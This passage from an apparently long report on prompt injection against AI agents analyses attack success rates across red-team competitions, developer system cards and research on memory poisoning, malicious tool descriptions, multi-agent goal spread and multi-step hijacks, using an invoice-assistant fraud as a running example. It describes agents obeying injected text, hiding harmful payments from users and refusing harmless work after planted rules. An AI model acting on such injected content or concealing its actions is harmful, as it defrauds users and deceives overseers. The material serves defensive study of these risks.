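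### Memory, other agents and unread logs

If an agent has no memory, an attacker has to hijack it again each time. Suppose a monthly attack on the invoice assistant has a 5% chance of working. Over a year, the company would expect the assistant to be hijacked in 0.6 months on average. If a successful attack also saves a note in memory that redirects every later session, that average rises to about 3.3 months. The higher figure assumes that nobody finds the note and that the assistant always follows it, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

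Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. This shows that the effect of a planted rule can persist across sessions, but not how often it does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark that evaluates attacks across sessions.

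The same survey argues that one compromised subagent can spread an attack through a whole group, because agents trust messages from their peers. If the company added an agent to match invoices to deliveries, a supplier could put false information in a delivery note, and the invoice assistant would receive it as a finding from that agent. It is uncertain whether the assistant would check the finding. Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment at Anthropic's request, noted preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic says it plans to study such settings.

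People also see less of what an autonomous agent does. Dziemian and colleagues argue that users tend to look only at the final reply, and that the full record of tool calls is too long and complex for them to inspect. In their competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the judges' criteria, which always included hiding the attack. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out the harmful action. The other replies either revealed the attack or failed some other criterion. A manager who read the reply carefully might catch the fraud, but only after the assistant had sent the payment. The competition didn't compare closer and looser supervision of agents, so the benefit of looking more often is an inference.

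### The size of the loss

An agent's permissions affect how much harm a hijack does more than how likely it is. Even if the invoice with the false "reserve account" instruction redirected the assistant every time, the company's loss would still depend on what the assistant can do.

| What the assistant is allowed to do | What the hijack could cost |
|---|---|
| Read emails and write a report | A false line in the report, which the manager may question |
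| Prepare payments for staff to release | One payment, if a member of staff releases it |
| Send payments of up to $5,000 | $5,000 for each transfer |
| Send payments of any size | Everything in the account |
| Change bank details in the ledger as well | Later payments too, including those that staff make by hand |
| Send email in the company's name as well | Money from customers who receive false payment instructions |

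The attacker's text and the model are the same in every row. Deng and colleagues found something similar on OpenClaw, where broad access to the host computer let an attacker assemble harmless-looking steps into a script that used up the machine's resources, which wouldn't have been possible with an agent that could only write replies.

A company can make its agent harder to hijack and still increase its own risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that an attack makes the agent send one payment at its $5,000 limit. The expected loss is $50 a month. If a better model cuts the chance to 0.2% and the company then raises the limit to $50,000, the expected loss doubles to $100. These numbers are invented, but people do tend to give more work to agents they trust.

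### Whether better models resist better

A more capable agent could plausibly be harder to hijack, because a model that plans can check whether a transfer to a reserve account helps to pay this month's approved invoices, and notice that it doesn't. Results so far on whether reasoning helps are mixed.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the moment when the agent read an injection, then let it continue several times from the same point. They measured how much of the outcome was already fixed at that moment as

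*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

where *p*(*s*) is the chance that the agent complies from starting point *s*, and *ȳ* is the overall rate of compliance. If every starting point always led to the same result, *V* would be 1. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Reasoning left the decision open for longer, which gave the model time to resist and also time to talk itself into complying.

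Reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model. In one banking task, Qwen3-8B's reasoning treated the injected text as a note from the user and alternated between it and the real task, and the model then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker. When Jia and colleagues restarted the model four times from halfway through that reasoning, it redirected the payment every time. In the banking cases where the attack could either succeed or fail, most of the runs that complied had discussed the injection early on, so discussing an injected instruction is not enough to keep a model from following it.

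*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also found that reasoning raised attack success in nearly every scenario for Qwen-Flash. For one attack on banking tasks, the rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but no better at detecting them.

Reasoning can make the same model harder to hijack in one setting and easier in another. In Anthropic's tests without added safeguards, reasoning cut the attack success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. For Opus 5, it made little difference in either setting. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on how easily agents are hijacked, so letting an agent think longer is not a dependable defence.

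General ability is a weak guide to vulnerability as well. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with their vulnerability in the competition. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable (*r* = −0.31), but with only 13 models the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In Anthropic's browser test, the more capable model was far more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, from the company's most capable line, and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

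Newer models can be much more resistant, however. The browser figure fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Guo and colleagues found that one fixed attack almost never worked on GPT-5.6, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but worked 67% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding tasks. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most such differences to the model family and how its developer trained it. That seems right, and it means a buyer can't infer a model's resistance from its ability at other work.

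Some attacks also fail because the agent tries to follow the attacker's instructions but isn't capable enough to carry them out. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this accounted for 18.0% of the failed attacks on GPT-4o and none of those on GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 explicitly refused or flagged only a third of the failed attacks and ignored the rest. If an agent ignores a malicious invoice without flagging it, the company avoids harm that day but doesn't learn that an attacker is writing to its accounts mailbox.

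Finally, complicated attacks have more ways to fail. If an attack needs *k* steps and each works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability *q*ᵏ. When each step works 80% of the time, a four-step attack succeeds about 41% of the time and an eight-step attack about 17%. Agents also fail at long tasks that users give them. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a single robot agent with no attacker present completed the easiest of three tasks in 70% of runs and the hardest in 20%. There is little reason to expect it to do better at an equally hard task for an attacker.

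This helps protect against an attack like the false supplier portal, which succeeds only if several steps go as the attacker intends. The protection weakens as agents become more reliable, because *q* rises for the attacker's steps too. There is almost no protection against the reserve-account invoice, which requires the assistant to make only one transfer.

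## Experiments in which content met during a task redirects the agent

The invoice with a request for a transfer to a "reserve account" would make a good test case. A researcher would build a simulated company with a mailbox, a ledger and a bank, then give an agent the finance manager's request. The mailbox would contain thirteen ordinary invoices and one with the attacker's paragraph. After the agent had worked through them, a program would check whether any money had reached the attacker's account.

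Most experiments on this kind of attack combine a legitimate task, a hostile item in the material the agent has to read, and an attacker's goal that a program can check. Researchers score different outcomes. They might record whether the agent started on the attacker's task (by preparing a transfer to the reserve account, say), whether the money arrived, whether the agent still paid the approved invoices, or whether its report to the manager mentioned the transfer.

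Evtimov and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark WASP to test agents that use websites, and found that the agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of cases but completed it in 0% to 17%. Some agents may have failed to finish just because they were bad at using websites, and this protection fades as agents improve. The starting rate is therefore the better guide to how easily an attacker can redirect an agent. The completion rate measures the harm an attack could do with the agents of that year.

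### Fixed attacks and new ones

Many of these tests follow the design of AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that covers only tool-calling agents. Dziemian and colleagues compared it with seven other benchmarks and found that none of the eight included coding agents or required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

An agent may resist a stock of ready-made attacks and still fall for new ones, a more basic weakness that AutoDojo's results also showed. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked an agent on AgentDojo's tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then developed its own attacks, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

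### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a three-week public competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by inventing attacks on 13 models. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. About 3% of some 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

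Each scenario began partway through a task. The organisers supplied the earlier conversation, including the user's request and the agent's first tool calls, and left a gap in one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. Participants wrote the text to fill the gap. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call tools several times. In 18 scenarios the agent worked through tools, as the invoice assistant does. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

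The harmful action was always close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email causes it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants mark messages as read all the time, so a filter that looks for strange actions would have little evidence that something was wrong. It would have the same difficulty detecting an extra payment made by an invoice assistant.

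An attack counted as successful only if it worked and stayed hidden from the user. A program first checked for the harmful action, then a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Every score had to be above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. Under these rules, an attack on the invoice assistant would succeed if the assistant paid the reserve account and told the manager only about the eleven approved invoices. If its report mentioned the extra transfer, the attack wouldn't count, even though the assistant had sent the money.

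Only 0.5% of attack attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that rate is less reassuring when broken down by scenario. In about 12,000 attempts, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, from which the organisers excluded four trial-round scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the competition closed.

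Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents resisted attacks better because their conversations came from real transcripts, which may resemble developers' safety training data. If so, the rate for tool-using agents may be high partly because their scenarios were more artificial.

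#### What kinds of attack worked

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 types. The most successful type, which worked 4.3% of the time, imitates the model's own reasoning so that the agent treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. Telling the agent to suspend its doubts worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. These rates are only slightly above the overall average of about 3%, so no type worked reliably. The organisers had turned reasoning off for most of the models, and imitating reasoning may work differently on agents that reason.

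A few attacks transferred much better across scenarios and models than these averages suggest. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that present the whole situation as a simulation with special controls. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model runs a company's invoice assistant would therefore benefit from developing attacks on the most resistant model available.

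Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks on resistant models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. That is plausible, but participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models better than they do. Attacks also often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first beaten. Success therefore depends partly on chance, and the competition ran each attack only once per model.

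#### Whether these rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers can rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, which also suggests that real attacks would succeed less often.

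But calling these rates an upper bound is too strong, because they are averages over everyone who took part, including beginners. A small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and a company with a determined enemy should expect someone like them. The agents also had only one turn each, so the competition didn't test attackers who respond to what an agent does.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

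AI developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's cards break down attack success rates by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in), number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on.

How often an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the environment the agent works in. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attacks succeeded in a coding environment, even across 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate for Opus 4.6 in a web browser was 80.4%, which safeguards cut to 7.4%. Against Mythos Preview, 1 browser attack in 148 succeeded without safeguards and none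 succeeded with them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 that also includes new results for older models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 per scenario in the browser. Both models had reasoning turned on.

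| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
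| Web browser | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% |

The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser, Anthropic combined these probes with automated approval of the agent's actions.

#### A stronger attacker

The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests is Shade, an automated system that Gray Swan trains to find working injections. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks for the second row of the table, and Opus 5's rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

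Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test, not a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used to test it. That is a fair reason not to expect a 91% success rate in practice. But the original version had the same advantage, so training on the test scenarios doesn't explain the difference between the two rows. If more training can raise the success rate this much, the 2.68% largely measured how good Gray Swan's attacker was at the time.

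The safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by about four-fifths. They did not reduce the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, which stayed at 40 out of 40. Safeguards like these are most valuable when an attacker can't try many times, or when someone notices the flagged attempts and acts before one succeeds.

#### Which model answered

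The Fable 5.1 figures partly reflect another model's performance. Fable has classifiers that watch for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology, and when one blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In coding, that model is Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that Anthropic sent to Fable 5.1 in the original coding test and that received a valid answer.

Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. Dividing 56.87% by 64% implies that attacks on Opus 4.8 worked almost nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

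The classifiers determined which requests each model received, so the results don't establish that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune or that the older model is the whole problem. An injected text that tries to make an agent run malicious code may look more like a cybersecurity request, so Fable 5.1 may have seen mainly the weaker attacks. A fair comparison would send the same attacks to both models.

The distinction hardly matters to the company. If its invoice assistant passes a request to an older model, the assistant is as vulnerable on that request as the older model is, whichever model the contract names.

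#### Other developers' models

The best figures for comparing developers come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, Opus 5 in 4.8% and Fable 5 in 6.5%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

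Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic chose to publish the results, and its own models did best. The test conditions also differed in ways that could favour either side. Anthropic's models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, though they did have the classifiers that route requests to older models. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other developers' models as the public uses them, with whatever protection that includes. Even so, these differences can't easily explain a gap as wide as 1% to 24%. Other developers have begun to use Gray Swan's injection tests. Reflection, which makes open-weight models, lists them among the outside evaluations in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

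Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. The September figures are a poor guide to the new version because a model can improve in one setting but not in another. Fable 5.1 was far more resistant than Fable 5 in computer use but barely different in the original coding test.

### Whether repeated attempts are independent

The simple formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, overestimated the attacker's success against Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. In computer use, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, so the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards.

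All 200 attempts failed in more than a fifth of scenarios. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded in more than 78.6% of scenarios by the eighth attempt, and the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. The reported percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so it seems that all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without any safeguards.

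The simplest explanation is that scenarios differ. Suppose there are only two, and attacks succeed 36% of the time in one and never in the other. The average success rate is 18%, yet even after a thousand attempts the attacker will have broken only half of them. More generally, if scenario *i* has success rate *pᵢ*, the expected share of *N* scenarios broken after *k* attempts is

1 − (1/*N*) Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ

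This is never higher than the figure from putting the average rate into the simple formula, and it is lower whenever *k* is greater than one and the scenarios differ. So the simple formula can overestimate even if the attempts within each scenario are independent. The results for Opus 4.6 show that independence and equal difficulty can't both hold, but they don't show which assumption is wrong. Also, with 11 successes in only 14 scenarios, the true share for similar scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

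The simple formula, which treats attempts as independent, has only a small error when attempts are few and success is rare. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.4% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. The formula would give a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the observed figure was 4.8%. A company could therefore use the formula for a handful of attempts against a resistant model, but not for hundreds.

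Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. Two hundred strange invoices in one mailbox might attract attention, but Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 0.4% of attempts succeed on average, one attempt at each of a thousand companies with similar assistants would produce about four successful attacks, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The success rate of a single attempt is therefore the right figure to use for attacks like this, and even a low rate can make the attack worthwhile.

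### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least six published attack success rates, including the competition results and the figures from The Decoder and Anthropic in earlier sections.

| What the testers counted | Rate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attempts in Anthropic's browser test | About 1% |
| Attacks that had beaten some model in the competition, run again | 2.5% |
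| Single attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 attempts on the same Gray Swan benchmark | 63% |

All of these figures are correct, but the first includes beginners' failed attempts, while the third leaves out attacks that had never succeeded. A developer advertising the model could therefore quote 0.5%, while a competitor could quote 63%.

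A model's ranking and its measured vulnerability can also change from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but when Dziemian and colleagues ran the successful attacks again, Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were more vulnerable, at 53% and 51% compared with Gemini's 45%. Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan when Anthropic released it, but attacks succeeded against it 29.7% of the time in the browser test that Anthropic reported in July.

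A model's score also depends on when it was released. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse than later ones on a benchmark made from the attacks. Anthropic therefore reports benchmark results only for models that weren't in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but all the scores look better than they would against attackers who had studied those models.

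Even results from one developer on one surface can mislead. The coding rates below come from three of Anthropic's cards. Digital Applied (2026) reported the June figures, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the July figures.

| Card | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 2.09% | – | 0.41% |
| July | 7.0% | 0.56% | – |
| September | 9.77%, on requests passed from Fable 5.1 | 2.68% | 9.70% |

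In the July card, Opus 5 did about twelve times better than Opus 4.8, but it looks slightly worse if its September figure is compared with Opus 4.8's June figure. Fable 5's rate rose more than twentyfold in three months, although Anthropic hadn't announced any change that would weaken it. The most likely reason is that the September tests were the first to include requests passed to older models. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of those meant for Fable 5 and 57% of those meant for Opus 5.

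Mistakes in test settings can have a similar effect. In September, Anthropic disclosed that runs Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking" for its Claude 5 models had in fact used reasoning. The July coding results for Opus 5, which seemed to show that reasoning made little difference, had therefore compared two sets of runs that both used reasoning. With the settings corrected, reasoning lowered Opus 5's rate from 3.61% to 2.68% in coding and from 3.57% to 0.18% in computer use. These results are better evidence that reasoning helps this model, at least in coding and computer use.

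The safest comparisons are between models in the same test, with the same attacker, number of attempts and safeguards. Even then, the percentages count every successful attack equally, regardless of how much harm it does. For example, Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks in its September card by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### What a zero means

A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though it is the result most likely to persuade a buyer. If the true success rate is 3/*n*, there is roughly a 5% chance that *n* independent attempts all fail. So 200 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. In the browser test with safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 110 scenarios. By the same reasoning, that result is compatible with an attacker breaking up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios,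 given the same number of attempts in each.

That calculation accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers have good reason to make theirs different. Anthropic developed its browser attacks by testing them against Opus 4.7, then used them on newer models. The absence of successful attacks against Opus 5 with safeguards shows that attacks designed for an older model no longer get through. It gives no evidence of what an attacker could do after a month of work on Opus 5 and its safeguards.

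An attack success rate near zero can rise sharply when the attacker is stronger. Gray Swan's original attacker succeeded in 0.15% of coding attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, the lowest rate of any model in the test without safeguards. The stronger attacker succeeded in 40.3% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues similarly cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

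Fixed tests are still useful for catching known problems. The company could keep a copy of the reserve-account invoice and run it several times against each new version of its assistant. A single transfer would prove that the assistant was vulnerable. If no run produced a transfer, the company could conclude only that this invoice probably no longer works, not that the assistant would resist the different one the next attacker will write.

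## Experiments with memory, tool descriptions, other agents and long conversations

Most attacks tested so far put a hostile instruction in the current task, and the agent reads it and acts on it in the same session. An attacker can also plant text that takes effect months later, reach the agent through a tool's description or a message from another agent, or spread an attack over so many steps that no single one contains the demand. Researchers have tested all of these since 2025, but their studies give the attacker very different powers. In some, the attacker writes directly into the agent's memory, which someone who can only email the invoice assistant could not do.

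### Memory

A memory entry must pass through four stages to do harm. First, the agent, or a separate program that monitors the conversation, selects information to keep and writes an entry. The entry then goes into a store, often after the program has reworded it. In a later session, a retrieval step picks entries that look relevant to the new request and adds them to the context. Finally, the model acts on them or ignores them.

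Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this in two equations:

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

*M* is the memory before the session, *U* is everything the user supplies (including attached documents), and *W* is the process that decides what to write to memory. In the later session, *R* retrieves entries relevant to the new input *U′*, and the model *G* produces the response *y*. The attacker has no direct access to *M* and takes no part in the later session, so a planted entry succeeds only if the agent writes it, retrieves it and uses it. The probability of success is the product of the conditional probabilities of these three steps.

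#### The sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. To ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, they added a reusable passage meant to make the assistant save a false memory about its user. One language model wrote versions of the passage and another criticised the failures, until one worked across many documents.

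They then tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 200 of which were meant to change what an agent would later do with its tools. For the later session, they removed the document, placed the false memory among harmless ones, and gave the agent a new task in a simulated environment built on OpenClaw. The table shows the results for memories meant to change the agent's actions, in tests where the model itself decided what to save.

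| Model | Saved the false memory | Acted on it, once retrieved for a related task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the saving stage. Once a false memory was saved, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. It also filtered memories about the user's preferences or beliefs much less strictly, saving 64.2% of them.

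Planting a false memory is much easier than triggering a harmful action with it. The retrieval step selected the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract is the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories about things such as preferences, not the rate of harmful actions. The figures for related requests apply to the invoice assistant, because a false note about Harlow Paper would come up when the assistant was paying suppliers.

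These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant. They also tried attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, this result shows that the attacks carry over to real products but doesn't measure how often a new one would work.

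Warnings in the system prompt helped, but unevenly. An optimised warning cut the share of false preference memories that Kimi K2.6 saved from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the attacking model could see the defended prompt and adapt to it, the share rose to 64.6%.

#### Records that imply a choice

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, steered agents towards riskier tools by planting memories that contained no commands. The agents had to choose between a cautious tool and a risky one, such as inspecting a failing server's logs or shutting the server down. The attacker added three records to a memory of 300 genuine ones: a statistic, an incident report and a best-practice rule, all favouring the risky tool. Across ten models and three sets of tasks, agents chose the risky tool 50.5% to 85.9% of the time.

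In one test, attacks using three records of different kinds succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for three of the same kind. When a statistic, a past incident and a company rule agree, an agent may treat them as independent evidence, even though one person wrote all three.

The main results assume that the attacker can write directly to the memory store. Anyone with such access to a company's systems could probably do worse than mislead its agent. When Zhang and colleagues planted the records through conversation instead, success fell by only 9.9 percentage points on average across four models. This is more realistic, but the attacker still talked to the agent as a user and had a copy of the instructions that its memory software follows. The planted records also lost influence as genuine ones filled the memory. With 2,000 genuine records, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time.

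This counts as hijacking if the false record changes what the agent thinks its operator wants, as a false company rule does. An agent that shuts down a server because of a false statistic is still trying to fix the server, so its goal hasn't changed.

#### Standing policies

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an attacker use ordinary conversation to plant an explicit policy, such as always using a particular tool, in an agent's memory. They then cleared the conversation and gave the agent harmless tasks in a fresh session, so that only the memory could carry the policy over. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on two common frameworks for building agents.

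With an empty or harmless memory, no agent departed from its safe procedure. With the planted policy, agents used the risky tool 97.2% to 100% of the time. Policies that changed the order of steps succeeded less often, 52.8% to 69.4% of the time. Such a policy could make the invoice assistant pay before checking the ledger. Agents also returned to the risky choice after the user had explicitly corrected them, because the correction left the stored entry in place.

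Rates near 100% are less surprising given that memory exists so that an agent will follow its user's standing preferences, and a real user might well ask an agent to "always use this tool". The study shows that agents almost always follow their memories. It is weaker evidence that an outsider can write to those memories, and the sleeper-memory study supports that claim better.

### Tool descriptions

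A hostile tool description can present the attacker's demand as a normal step in using the tool, and it can take effect before any tool runs. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, points out that tests with instructions hidden in a tool's output can't detect this.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious tool's name and description alone could make an agent choose the tool and hand private information to it. The attacker publishes the tool on a public platform, and the user has to install it. The attacker can't see the user's conversation or other tools, but can practise on a copy of the agent. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write the descriptions, rewarding those that made the practice agent pick the tool and pass on as much of its context as possible. They used 800 simulated users for training and 200 others for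 the main test.

When the attacker wanted the user's request, agents picked the malicious tool for 92% of users and then passed the request on almost word for word. They picked it for 89% of users when the attacker wanted the conversation history and 86% when the attacker wanted the list of installed tools. A cruder description, with a command to ignore the other tools, worked for only 14% of users. The successful descriptions present the private information as necessary for a correct result, as it is for many honest tools, and contain no such command.

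If the finance manager installed a malicious "invoice checker", the assistant might treat the manager's request and the conversation so far as required inputs and send them to the tool. This would be a serious leak, but the assistant would still be trying to pay the approved invoices. The experiment therefore shows that a tool description can redirect an agent's actions, but not that it can replace the agent's objective. The experiment also starts with the tool already installed, and getting it installed is the hardest step for the attacker.

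### Messages from other agents

An attack on a group of agents can target the individual agents or the system that coordinates them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) studies attacks on the coordinating system, in which planted content imitates the status information that agents use to decide which of them acts next. The attacker only needs to get one agent to read a web page or file containing that content.

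*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of whether a goal can spread between agents. Six coding agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent had a different system prompt, which gave it a cause to spread, and it could only send messages. The causes ranged from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over humans, and a language model had refined the prompts over many rounds to make them spread better.

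Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the cause at the end. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that had been writing code began to discuss whales, set up a project on recording them, and noted it in their memory files. This is hijacking in the narrow sense, since the agents took up an objective that nobody had assigned.

Harmful causes spread less well. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the cause of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. A brief warning in the agents' system prompts protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

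The attack would also be harder for an outsider than it was in the experiment. The researchers wrote the first agent's system prompt, so they fully controlled one agent from the start. An attacker who could only send documents to a company would first have to convert an agent through those documents. In a variant where the first agent could message only one colleague, which could reach the others, the cause seldom spread past that colleague. A company where only one agent reads outside mail would be more like this variant.

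*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who controls some of the content an agent processes but no agents. Its attacks through messages between agents, which filters on incoming content did not inspect, succeeded 31% of the time. Agents can refuse to pass an attack on. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried more than 14 ways of getting an agent to broadcast hostile instructions to others, including instructions hidden in images and fake configuration settings, and the agent refused each time. The case involved one agent and one tester, so it doesn't show that agents usually refuse.

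### Long conversations

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, built a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. In two of its five types of attack, the user is the attacker. The other three work through content that the agent reads, and are closer to goal hijacking:

- Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's, one step at a time.
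- Objective drifting gradually replaces the user's goal with the attacker's.
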